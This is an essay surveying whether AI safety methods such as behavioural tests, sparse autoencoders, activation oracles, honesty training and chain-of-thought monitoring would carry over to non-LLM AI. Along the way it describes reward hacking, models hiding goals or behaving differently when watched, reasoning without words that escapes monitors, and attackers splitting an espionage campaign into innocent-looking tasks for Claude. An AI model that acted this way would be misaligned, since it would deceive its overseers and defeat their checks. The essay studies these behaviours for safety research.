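Ruthenis's phrase "nearly no data" fits the bottom row. At 30 percent, the evidence is weak but still useful. It would be weaker in every row if alignment were hard only for more powerful systems. A reviewer of the essay made a similar point, that the theories that predict catastrophe from advanced AI also predict roughly the good behaviour we see in current models. The reviewer still thought Ruthenis had overstated the case, because a model that predicts the decisions of people and other agents might learn to act like an agent itself.

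The argument also risks becoming circular. If scheming shows that an AI is dangerous, but the absence of scheming shows only that it is not real AGI, no amount of good behaviour can count as evidence of alignment. To avoid this, researchers need a way to identify the relevant kind of planning without relying on whether the AI behaves badly.

Current LLMs can complete day-long software tasks, which requires some ability to choose actions that lead towards a distant result. This makes the premise less plausible than it was in 2023, though it does not show that LLMs form hidden plans of their own. Ruthenis also thought developers could scale LLMs up a thousandfold without creating dangerous agency only on the condition that they kept the training setup of the time, and they have since added much more RL.

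That change resembles a scenario in the essay in which a researcher correctly concludes that one kind of AI is safe, then makes a small change to remove a limit on its abilities. The change also removes the property that made it safe, but the researcher still thinks of the system as an ordinary LLM with a minor improvement. Safety knowledge could become obsolete in this way without anyone announcing a new paradigm.

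### Whether weaker versions would come first

Greenblatt's main reply to Byrnes is that people would build a worse version of the new system before a complete one. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, or work only in combination with an LLM. Developers would use it anyway if it was profitable, which would give safety researchers time to study it. Greenblatt expects a gradual transition even if something quite different replaces LLMs, so his argument does not rely on LLMs reaching superintelligence.

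A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt suggests that about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern LLM, but reaching today's models took years of research. Another commenter argued that because evolution improves brains through small changes, most parts of the human learning algorithm must have been useful before the whole existed. Someone else replied that engineers who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might see nothing work until they added the last part, even though the engine's design had developed gradually.

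Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player but little more to become strongly superhuman. Greenblatt estimates that the second step took 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects smaller gains for future AI at the level of top human experts, where each tenfold increase in computation might add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, covering the same distance of 5.5 standard deviations would take roughly 40,000 times as much computation, which companies might not be able to supply in a few months.

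Byrnes answers that the transition would be slow only if some obstacle let the new system do impressive things that LLMs cannot, but kept it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot think of such an obstacle. He expects researchers to make the algorithm efficient while it is still working on toy problems. He also expects decades of neuroscience papers to help them with the remaining details.

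He also doubts that adding imitation would make progress smoother. A person who automatically repeated everything other people said would probably have more trouble understanding them. Greenblatt replies that learning from human data need not be so crude. Programs that learned from human games played Go quite well before AlphaZero, and LLMs already apply what they learn from human code to new tasks.

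Byrnes agrees with the other side that people are already building weak forms of such systems, but he claims these will attract little attention until they can do something LLMs cannot. As LLMs improve, a new system has to become more capable before it stands out, so progress on LLMs could make its arrival seem more sudden. Once it did stand out, companies could move quickly. Astral Codex Ten points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, and that companies now have the computing power ready.

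But safety researchers can study an obscure, commercially unsuccessful system, provided its weaknesses resemble those of its successors. Byrnes is less hopeful about this than Greenblatt. He points out that researchers have had RL agents with indifferent or harmful objectives for decades and still do not know how to write a reward that would make a powerful agent care about people.

Developers might instead add the missing abilities to LLMs. *My research agenda and work* tries to predict the problems of "loosely brainlike" AGI, which it describes as LLMs with extra human-like cognitive abilities. It accepts that Byrnes's kind of system might overtake these hybrids. A hybrid would begin with an LLM's knowledge of human values, but if it also learned continually, tests of a fixed model might still become outdated. Less safety knowledge would be lost than Byrnes expects, and the methods most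 affected would be those that assume the model does not change.

### If LLMs stall

Another objection is that even if LLMs will stall, the problem is not urgent. One forum commenter argued that so many people expect AGI soon only because LLMs have succeeded, and that this reason disappears if LLMs turn out to be a dead end. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core learning algorithm, and the commenter saw no reason to expect them to find it in the next ten years.

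A second commenter replied that computing power is a separate reason, because researchers can now run many experiments that use about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. Even so, the commenter put the chance of AGI within ten years at only about 20 percent if LLM progress stalled.

Byrnes's rough estimate for the new paradigm, 5 to 25 years from 2025, does not depend on LLMs reaching AGI. He points out that the field went from no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. But he accepts that the new paradigm could take longer than 25 years and that nobody knows. He thinks even a 25-year wait would justify working on the problem now, just as people already plan for climate change and retirement. The objection makes an early date less likely, but it does not undermine his argument about alignment.

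### A large reset with little warning

On Byrnes's view, the capability date is very uncertain and the safety date is probably well after it. The earlier worked example put a new paradigm's average dates at 15 years for capability and 20 for safety, which gave safety a 16 percent chance of coming first. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years suggests a wider spread in the capability date. Raising its standard deviation from 3 years to 8 raises safety's chance to 29 percent, because dangerous AI is then more likely to arrive very late. With that wider spread, safety's chance would be 5 percent if the safety date averaged 30 years, and 50 percent if research on the new system brought the average down to 15.

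If safety researchers waited until the new paradigm looked promising, they could have too little time to rebuild their work. By Gan's numbers, replacing all of a company's safety knowledge would take 17 to 47 months, while Byrnes expects at most two years of warning. Rebuilding could take longer if LLMs did less of the research than Gan's scenario assumes.

Byrnes does not think the problem is hopeless. He argues that human brains also choose actions through RL and planning, yet most people are not ruthless. He thinks our innate drives include something that produces compassion, and he guesses that programmers could express it in dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows how to write that code, but researchers can study brains and design reward functions before brain-like AGI exists.

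Some of that work could be useful even if Byrnes is wrong about LLMs. He expects that an LLM that became AGI would probably do so by relying much more on RL and by learning continually. Its developers would face many of the same problems with rewards, testing and supervision, though they would start with a model that had learned a great deal from people.

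## The view that much safety work carries over, technique by technique

The 2026 forum post that defines an LLM by its order of training considers LLM safety methods one at a time. Its writer was surprised by how many might work on other kinds of AI. The writer assumes a non-LLM AI that is at least as capable as today's LLMs but not wildly superhuman, and that developers can train to do specific things. These assumptions exclude the sudden jump to superintelligence that Byrnes fears.

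The post argues that aligned LLMs could help build and supervise whatever comes next. It also claims that researchers can apply existing methods directly to a new kind of system. This second claim is easier to test, and researchers have already tried several of these methods on unusual language models and on robots.

### What each method assumes

A method that assumes less about a system should work on more kinds of system. Some methods require only that people can observe the system's behaviour. A commenter who had worked on Google DeepMind's plan said that much research on controlling untrusted AI assumes even less, only that the AI is a program running on a computer.

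Other methods need a trained neural network, because they record its internal activity or change its behaviour through training. They might work on a network that learned chess by playing against itself, but not on a program made of hand-written rules.

*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) argues that chain-of-thought monitoring would fail on a system that did not use natural language, and that current methods for studying a network's inner workings might not apply outside transformers.

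These assumptions also affect how well methods work together. Developers hope to combine several imperfect protections so that one catches what another misses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that if ten independent methods each fail 10 percent of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if the methods always fail under the same conditions, using all ten gives no more protection than using one.

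A change of paradigm could be one of those conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three monitors read a system's reasoning and each misses a dangerous plan 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. But if there is a 30 percent chance that the dangerous system has no readable reasoning, the overall chance of missing the plan is about 30 percent. A fourth monitor of the same kind would barely help. Adding a behavioural test that missed half of all dangerous plans, but worked equally well on any system, would cut the chance to about 15 percent.

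### Behavioural evaluations

A behavioural evaluation puts a system in a situation and scores what it does. Developers use such tests to learn, for example, whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or will deceive people to finish a task. A tool called Petri automates much of the work by having one AI model play the people and software that the tested model deals with, and another grade the conversation. The forum post predicts that evaluations like these will run on non-LLM AIs without modification.

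That depends on whether the new system can take the same inputs. A test in which a model discovers compromising emails only works on a system that can read email. The AI imagined in the post could do this, but the first weak versions of a new paradigm might not be able to, and Greenblatt hopes researchers will have time to study those versions.

The same test can work for different types of robot model and still miss important differences between them. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A *world-action model* also learns to predict how the scene will change. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven models of these two types on simulated tasks such as moving objects, and six of them succeeded 95 to 98 percent of the time.

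Models with similar scores behaved very differently, which an evaluator who counted only successes would have missed. The vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 96.6 percent of trials and the world-action model Cosmos Policy in 98 percent, but π0.5 moved objects it should have left alone about 19 times as far as Cosmos Policy did. Another world-action model, FastWAM, disturbed these objects about as much as π0.5 did, so predicting the future did not guarantee careful behaviour.

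A test also covers only the system that researchers run. The 2025 essay on whether LLM alignment will scale describes a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks for Claude. If the first dangerous AI is a large group of models working together, each model might pass a safety test that the whole group would fail. Researchers could reuse their testing software, but they would need to test the group as a whole.

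### Sparse decomposition

A neural network's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a single number often contributes to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few items, called *features*, from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on web addresses and another on French text. Researchers can test whether a feature affects what the model does by strengthening or removing it.

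The forum post gives three reasons why this should work beyond LLMs. First, a general AI needs only a small part of its knowledge for any particular task. Second, a few active components are easier to understand than thousands. Third, different AIs may learn similar concepts, so researchers might be able to translate an unfamiliar component into a concept they know from LLMs. The method requires that researchers can record the AI's internal activity and that the dictionary can represent it.

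The standard dictionary doesn't quite fit recurrent language models. These models compress the previous text into a memory of fixed size and update it with each new piece of text. In several recent designs, each update is a grid of numbers, whereas the items in a standard dictionary are lists of numbers. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built a dictionary of grids. To test it, Young replaced one of the model's own updates with an item from the dictionary and compared the model's next predictions with the originals.

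In 92.4 percent of 4,851 cases on a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, inserting the item kept the predictions closer to the originals than deleting the update did. The figure was 88.1 percent for Mamba-2, another recurrent model. These results show that the dictionary captured something useful, but doing better than deletion is a weak test. The same method did no better than chance on a larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. When Young retrained the dictionary from a different random start, fewer than 1 percent of the individual items reappeared, although the broad types did. An item that seemed to indicate deception might therefore be missing from a second dictionary for the same model.

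Diffusion language models needed different changes. An ordinary LLM writes from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over many passes. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models. They had to choose whether to train the autoencoders on the blanks or on the words already filled in, and how to strengthen a feature over repeated passes. With these changes, the method often worked better than on comparable LLMs. In the deep layers, its combined score for changing the topic and keeping the text fluent was typically 2 to 10 times as high, but at one middle layer an ordinary LLM did better.

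Small choices in how sparse autoencoders were used mattered more for robots. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five vision-language-action models. One seemingly harmless choice was whether to average a robot's internal activity over the movements it was planning. When the researchers replaced the activity in π0.5 with a reconstruction from the averaged version, the model's success rate fell from 81 to 3 percent. Averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object and handling it. Averaging made almost no difference on SmolVLA, and it raised the success rate on X-VLA from 51 to 80 percent.

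The usual accuracy measure did not reveal the failure, since the averaged reconstructions captured more than 95 percent of the variation in π0.5's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about high scores. If an automated measure does not distinguish a trained network from one with random weights, a high score on a new kind of system is weak evidence that anyone understands it. Changing a feature and observing what happens provides more convincing evidence.

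Sparse decomposition might also help researchers test Ruthenis's claim that LLMs lack dangerous planning without relying on whether the models behave badly. Mai and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to sort features in robot-control models into memorised patterns, reactions to the present scene and predictions about the future. The clearest predictive features appeared in a model that generates a future scene before selecting movements. Predicting where a cup will be is very different from planning in secret, but researchers could try the same approach on more capable agents.

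### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

The idea that different AIs learn similar concepts, which the forum post calls the *natural representation hypothesis*, matters beyond sparse decomposition. If it is true, researchers could carry over their tools and also some of what they know about particular concepts.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, tested the idea on the transformer Pythia and the recurrent model Mamba. They trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features on every layer of both models, then ran the models on the same million pieces of text. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity rose and fell with it most closely.

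The average correlation between these best matches was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same model. Switching from a transformer to a recurrent model therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than the randomness in training did. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models, so the result depended on finding the right units to compare.

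The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A concept such as deception is likely to be complex, so it may transfer less well than average. Mamba also tended to store information about a piece of text one position later than researchers would expect from a transformer. A tool that always read the same position could miss it.

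Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, reported a more dramatic result, that 99.98 percent of Mamba's features aligned strongly with features in a Pythia model. But they counted two features as aligned if both were active in more than 35 percent of the places where either was, a threshold they chose after seeing the data. Even the best pair overlapped in only 41 percent of those places. They did not measure how much overlap would arise by chance, so their result adds little to the earlier study.

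A more basic limit of these experiments is that Pythia and Mamba learned to predict the same collection of text. Mamba and the diffusion models count as LLMs even under the forum post's narrow definition. The experiments changed how the network processes information, but not its main source of knowledge. They therefore support the hypothesis much more strongly for a new architecture than for Byrnes's brain-like AGI, which would not get its behaviour from imitating text.

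The study by Grant and colleagues also tested ACT, a small model that learns to control robot arms without using language and so is less like an LLM than the five vision-language-action models. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the model attempted another. This often made the vision-language-action models follow the recorded task, but it had no effect on ACT in ten trials. ACT is too small, and the experiment too limited, to support a firm conclusion. Comparing an LLM with a capable agent that had learned mainly from its own experience would test the hypothesis much better.

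### Translating internal activity into text

With sparse autoencoders, people still have to work out what thousands of features mean. Some newer methods produce an English description instead. An *activation oracle* is an LLM that takes a model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one game, a model gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best previous method that used internal activity. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, a method that used only the model's written answers did better than the oracle.

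In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models. One describes some of an LLM's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the original activity.

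Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions sometimes indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this down. They also contained mistakes, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty, so the researchers paid more attention to repeated themes than to details.

In both methods, the model that reads the activity starts as a copy of the model that produced it, an advantage that a new paradigm could remove. If a system had never learned English, a copy of it could not explain the activity in English. Developers could attach an ordinary LLM to the system instead, but they would have to teach the LLM what the unfamiliar activity meant.

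Rewarding accurate reconstruction would not be enough to make the descriptions true or even readable, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even copies of the original LLM wrote nonsense at first, because they had never received internal activity as input. The researchers solved this by first training the models on summaries of the text that had produced the activity, and later penalised large changes in how the describing model wrote. For an agent that learned from physical experience, someone would have to create a substitute for those summaries.

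If the natural representation hypothesis holds, researchers might save work by translating the new system's activity into the corresponding activity of an LLM, then describing it with existing tools. The forum post cites work that translated between the internal codes of different models without any examples of matching codes. It is much less certain that this would work between an LLM and a very different learner.

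Checking the translations would also be harder. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can appear to read a model's hidden knowledge when it has only reconstructed the nearby text and answered from that. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle reported no sign of deception in a new system, researchers would need another method to tell whether deception was absent or the oracle had missed it.

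Repeating the work for a new system could at least take little compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters in 10 hours on one advanced chip, and one for a model with 70 billion in 90 chip-hours. But finding a suitable training method for an unfamiliar system could take far longer than running that method.

### Honesty training

Honesty training rewards a system for making true statements, including statements about its own behaviour. In one version, developers ask a model to confess any rule-breaking at the end of a task, and they reward an accurate confession even if the model cheated. Another version uses the lie detector that Cundy and Gleave trained on an LLM's internal activity. According to the forum post, techniques like these could plausibly transfer.

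Training a system to confess requires that it can describe its actions and that developers know the truth in enough cases to reward it correctly. A lie detector also needs internal activity that differs between lies and honest statements. An LLM begins with some idea of what a confession is because it has learned from human writing. A system without that background might have to learn the idea from confession training, and it could learn something slightly different, such as admitting only to mistakes that developers can detect.

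Dung and Mai identify the same danger in LLMs, which might be honest during training but dishonest in situations that training did not cover. The successful experiments on LLMs are a reason to try honesty training on a new paradigm, but weak evidence that it will work there.

### Deliberately misaligned test models

In one exercise, a team deliberately misaligns a model by giving it a hidden objective, and another team tries to discover that objective. The forum post suggests that researchers could run this exercise on any non-LLM AI that they knew how to train. They could also reuse some training tasks, such as programming problems with scoring flaws that a model can exploit.

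The main weakness is that an artificial fault may not resemble one that arises naturally. A simple hidden goal planted in a new system might be easy to find, while a goal that developed over months of continual learning could be much harder.

Old findings from these experiments can also be fragile. Researchers have reported *emergent misalignment*, in which training an LLM on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had also suggested that a little good training could quickly reverse the damage, but Rao, Gong and colleagues found that this fast recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for differences in answer length.

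Karvonen and colleagues had similar trouble producing the effect. They trained six models to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and mixed in ordinary conversations. Only one became broadly misaligned.

The effect might not occur in a very different system. Dung and Mai note that it seems to involve "evil" characters that LLMs learn to represent during pre-training. They see no particular reason to expect it in a system trained without pre-training or RL. An agent that never learned to imitate human characters could avoid this problem but could have others that no experiment on LLMs would reveal.

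### Reading chains of thought

The forum post accepts that research on chains of thought would transfer poorly. Monitoring a chain of thought requires readable text that reflects what determines the system's decisions. A few general techniques might still have counterparts. For example, researchers can restart a model many times from partway through its reasoning to see how often it reaches the same conclusion, and they might be able to do something similar with a system that reasons without words.

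Some experimental models already do part of their reasoning this way. A method called Coconut trains an LLM to pass its internal state to the next reasoning step without turning it into a word. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) points out that this training helps the model reach the right output but does not require each state to match a step a person would recognise.

Even so, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found readable reasoning in models of this type. On school-level mathematics problems, researchers could recover the steps by converting each internal state into the words it most closely matched. Results were less clear on ProsQA, a logic test. Other researchers had described a model that seemed to explore several solutions at once, but they had not shown that it needed this reasoning to answer the questions.

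How a model is trained may affect how well people can follow its reasoning. On ProsQA, researchers found that models trained from the start to reason without words explored many possibilities in parallel, while those adapted from ordinary LLMs did not. It is unclear whether this holds for models with more than two layers. If it does, a system that first learned to reason in human language might remain easier to follow than one that never did.

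Huginn-3.5B can reason without writing out its steps, by running the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that what the model's internal states seemed to represent changed sharply from one layer to the next. How much researchers could understand of those states also depended strongly on the decoding tool they used.

Extra repetitions improved Huginn's mathematics only slightly, and it remained far behind models that wrote out their reasoning. As long as written reasoning works better, companies have a practical reason to keep it. A design that reasoned better without words would remove that reason while making AI more capable. Dangerous capability could then arrive earlier, and reading a model's reasoning, one of the most useful safety methods, could become obsolete.

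### When a test still runs but no longer predicts behaviour

The forum post considers a more fundamental objection than the loss of readable text, which is that a new AI system might generalise differently from an LLM. Suppose a personality test reliably identifies LLMs that flatter their users. A different kind of AI could take the same test, but its score might not predict how it treats people in other situations.

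Suppose half of all new systems are dangerous. Among LLMs, a test passes 90 percent of the safe ones and 30 percent of the dangerous ones, so passing raises the probability that a model is safe from 50 to 75 percent. In a new paradigm, the same test might pass 90 percent of both groups, so passing would provide no evidence of safety. Developers would see the overall pass rate rise from 60 to 90 percent and might mistake this for an improvement in safety.

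Current robots already show that a good score can be misleading. The models that Grant and colleagues studied can succeed in more than 90 percent of simulated tasks. But a robot that had learned to put soup in a basket missed it completely when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres. In another test, π0.5 was told not to do a task and did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

The researchers traced much of this behaviour to movements that the models had tied to fixed positions. They confirmed this on a real robot arm by moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres and then inserting activity recorded during an earlier task. The arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials.

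Looking inside the models might not have prevented the mistake. A simple detector could identify the type of instruction from a model's internal activity with more than 99 percent accuracy, even when the instruction had little effect on what the robot did. Likewise, two AI systems could represent honesty similarly while only one acts on it. So evidence that networks learn the same concepts is weaker evidence that they will behave alike.

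The problem also exists in the current paradigm. Dung and Mai judge that six of the seven alignment techniques they examine could fail if a system generalises from its training in a dangerous way. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. These judgements are not experimental results, but they suggest that a new paradigm would worsen an existing weakness.

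Researchers could recheck their tests by building deliberately misaligned versions of the new system, but a handful of successes would not prove much. A test that caught ten out of ten such models might still miss about a quarter of similar ones, since a test with a 74 percent detection rate would catch all ten about 5 percent of the time. The uncertainty would be greater if natural misalignment differed from the kind researchers had created.

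### Tools, experiments and old results

People who disagree about transfer may be thinking of different things. Tools usually transfer most easily. Testing software can work on the first day if the new system accepts the same inputs, and code for training a sparse autoencoder is a starting point even if researchers have to change the design.

Repeating an experiment takes longer, because the new system has to exist and be safe enough to study. The forum post argues that good research questions and experimental designs will still save time, especially if LLM coding assistants do much of the work. Relying on an old result is the riskiest choice. For example, a kind of training that made LLMs more honest may not do the same for another kind of AI.

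Most of the evidence here supports reusing tools with some changes and repeating experiments, which would bring the safety date forward but still require new research. In the earlier example based on Gan's numbers, a company that lost half its safety knowledge needed 8.6 months to rebuild it with all its computing power devoted to safety. If existing tools and experimental designs doubled the speed of that research, rebuilding would take 4.3 months.

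That saving is useful only if researchers get those 4.3 months. If Greenblatt is right that weaker versions will come first, researchers could repeat many experiments before the new system became dangerous. If Byrnes is right that the system could become superintelligent within a single training run, only methods that worked almost immediately would help, and researchers would have little chance to check whether the results were still reliable.

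| Technique | What it needs | What could break it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluations | Observable behaviour and suitable inputs | Different generalisation, or behaviour that changes during tests | The same tests run on different robot models, but success rates hide important differences |
| Sparse decomposition | A neural network with internal activity that researchers can record | An unfamiliar form of memory, or a poor choice of how to process the activity | Works on some recurrent, diffusion and robot models after changes, with several serious failures |
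| Translating activity into text | Internal activity and a model that can learn to describe it | No copy that understands language, invented details or blind spots | Useful on LLMs; similar features in Pythia and Mamba offer indirect support for transfer |
| Honesty training | A trainable system that can make statements people can check | Honesty only where developers can detect lies | Promising results on LLMs, with little evidence about other paradigms |
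| Deliberately misaligned test models | A system that researchers can train to have a known fault | Natural faults that differ from the artificial ones | The approach should be repeatable, but some LLM findings depend on minor details of the training data |
| Reading chains of thought | Readable reasoning that reflects how the system makes decisions | Reasoning without words, or text that hides the real reasons | Researchers can recover some silent reasoning in models adapted from LLMs, but results vary with the task and decoding tool |

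## What earlier changes of method left standing in alignment research

Alignment research has already been through one large change in the kind of AI it studies. Around 2016, agents that learned by trial and error in games and simulations looked like a likely route to AGI. A few years later, LLMs had become the leading approach, and from 2024 companies began applying much more RL to them. What happened to the earlier safety work is some evidence of how much would survive another change.

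### Safety research on game-playing agents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an imagined office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to work (a side effect), or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up (reward hacking). While still learning, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket, so it needs safe exploration. It might also use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Nobody would have time to check all its decisions. Amodei and colleagues thought some of these problems made sense only in reinforcement learning, but they expected similar ones in other kinds of AI.

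Side effects proved hard to define. If designers penalised a robot for every change to a room, it would also try to stop other people from changing things. They could instead penalise only differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing, but it is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box to suddenly do nothing. Another idea was to penalise influence, measured by how precisely the robot could control what happened next. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the robot very little influence, because it has only two settings.

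*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents eight safety problems as tiny worlds, each at most ten squares wide. An agent sees a reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In the boat race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, but it earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, so it can cheat by stepping back and forth over one arrow. In another world, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and the designers want it to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

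Leike and colleagues chose these problems with AGI in mind. Two leading RL agents of the time learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score wherever the reward and the score differed. This was unsurprising, since their training gave them no information about the hidden score.

Other researchers developed mathematical theories of idealised agents, asking, for example, how to build an agent that neither resists nor seeks interruption. According to Leike and colleagues, theorists found that agents trained with an algorithm called Q-learning stay indifferent to interruption when people override their actions, because the algorithm learns the value of an action regardless of what the agent actually does next. Policy-gradient methods, which directly make successful actions more likely, lack this property unless modified. Developers later used policy-gradient methods to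 train LLMs, so the reassuring result about Q-learning did not apply to that training.

### From backflips to chatbots

Learning from human preferences survived the change best. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where people could recognise good behaviour but not write a formula for it. Christiano had argued for prosaic alignment the year before, and the paper was an attempt at it.

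People watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score, *r*, and the agent trained by RL to earn high scores. The method links scores to choices as follows:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^(*r*ₐ) / (e^(*r*ₐ) + e^(*r*ᵦ))

Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the scores of clips A and B. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 percent, and a lead of two points to 88 percent. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 percent chance that the person answered at random.

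On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match RL with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a lot on most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agents did.

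The method could also fail when all the feedback came at the start of training. In one follow-up test, a program standing in for the human judges gave feedback only then. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people needed to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changed.

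Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early LLM. People now chose the best of four pieces of text. To prevent high-scoring nonsense, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the pre-trained model:

training reward = *r* − *β* × log(*π* / *ρ*)

Here *π* is the probability that the new model gives a particular answer, *ρ* is the probability that the pre-trained model gives it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for an answer that has become 100 times as likely is about 4.6*β*. The robot experiments had no equivalent penalty, because those agents had no pre-trained knowledge of human writing to preserve.

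After training on 5,000 comparisons, the new model wrote in a style that people preferred to the original's 86 percent of the time. The summarization models needed 60,000 comparisons and mostly copied whole sentences from the article, yet judges preferred their summaries to ones written by humans. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some judges were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy, in which case the models had learned to satisfy that shortcut.

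Researchers had to repeat the experiment on language to find out that the lesson from Pong transferred only partly. Continuing to collect feedback during training clearly helped with summaries, where judges preferred the result 71 percent of the time on one dataset, but made no clear difference to writing style.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used larger models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Models trained on Reddit posts also wrote good summaries of news articles, without further training on news. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and then rank answers from the models. People preferred answers from the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had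 175 billion. On tasks where the model should have used only the information in the prompt, the new models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

This became a standard way to train chatbots. The comparisons, the reward model and the use of RL all came from the work on robots and games, but researchers had to add the drift penalty, examples of good answers and a lot of human labour. They also needed a pre-trained LLM that could already write, since the method did not provide that ability.

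Christiano and Leike worked on both the 2017 and the 2022 papers, so their skills may have transferred even where the details of the experiments did not. It is hard to separate the value of the early results from the value of the experience gained by producing them.

### Later uses of Safety Gym and SafeLife

Safety Gym is a set of tasks from OpenAI in which simulated robots try to reach goals without hitting obstacles. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) described it as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe RL, so the reputation that benchmarks from the same period have for leading nowhere is wrong in its case.

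Safety Gym relied on software that lost support after 2021, so Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, with more robots and tasks. They used it to compare 16 algorithms in 54 environments. *SafeDreamer* (2023) tested a method that lets agents plan with a world model on five of the new tasks. The benchmark therefore remained in use after its original code was replaced, though mainly among people who still studied robots and simulations.

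SafeLife, the Partnership on AI's game-like benchmark for side effects, did less well. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) cited it, but forum writers who reviewed safety benchmarks in 2022 found that it had attracted limited interest. Attempts to write a general penalty for side effects also seem to have had little influence on how companies train chatbots.

The mathematics behind Safety Gym did reach LLMs. In constrained RL, an agent maximises its reward while keeping some measure of harm, called the cost, below a limit. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this to chatbots by training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training then aims to maximise the average of

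*r* − *λ* × (*c* − *d*)

where *r* is helpfulness, *c* is harm, *d* is the permitted average harm and *λ* is the weight on harm, which the training process adjusts. Suppose a detailed answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harm, while a cautious answer scores 6 and 0. The detailed answer wins if *λ* is below two thirds, and the cautious one wins if it is higher.

A limit on average harm still permits some very harmful answers if most others are harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later work that replaces this limit with stronger guarantees. The paper itself proposes applying the trade-off while the model answers, without retraining it. So researchers are still developing a formal framework that predates LLMs, but the protection it offers depends on a harm score learned from human judgements.

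Safe exploration became somewhat less urgent because a chatbot, unlike a robot, can usually try bad answers during training without causing harm. If future agents learn by acting in the world, as Silver and Sutton propose, the problem becomes important again.

### Reward hacking under heavier RL

Reward hacking never disappeared, and the drift penalty of 2019 was partly a defence against it. But the problem became more prominent with heavier RL, as Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating showed.

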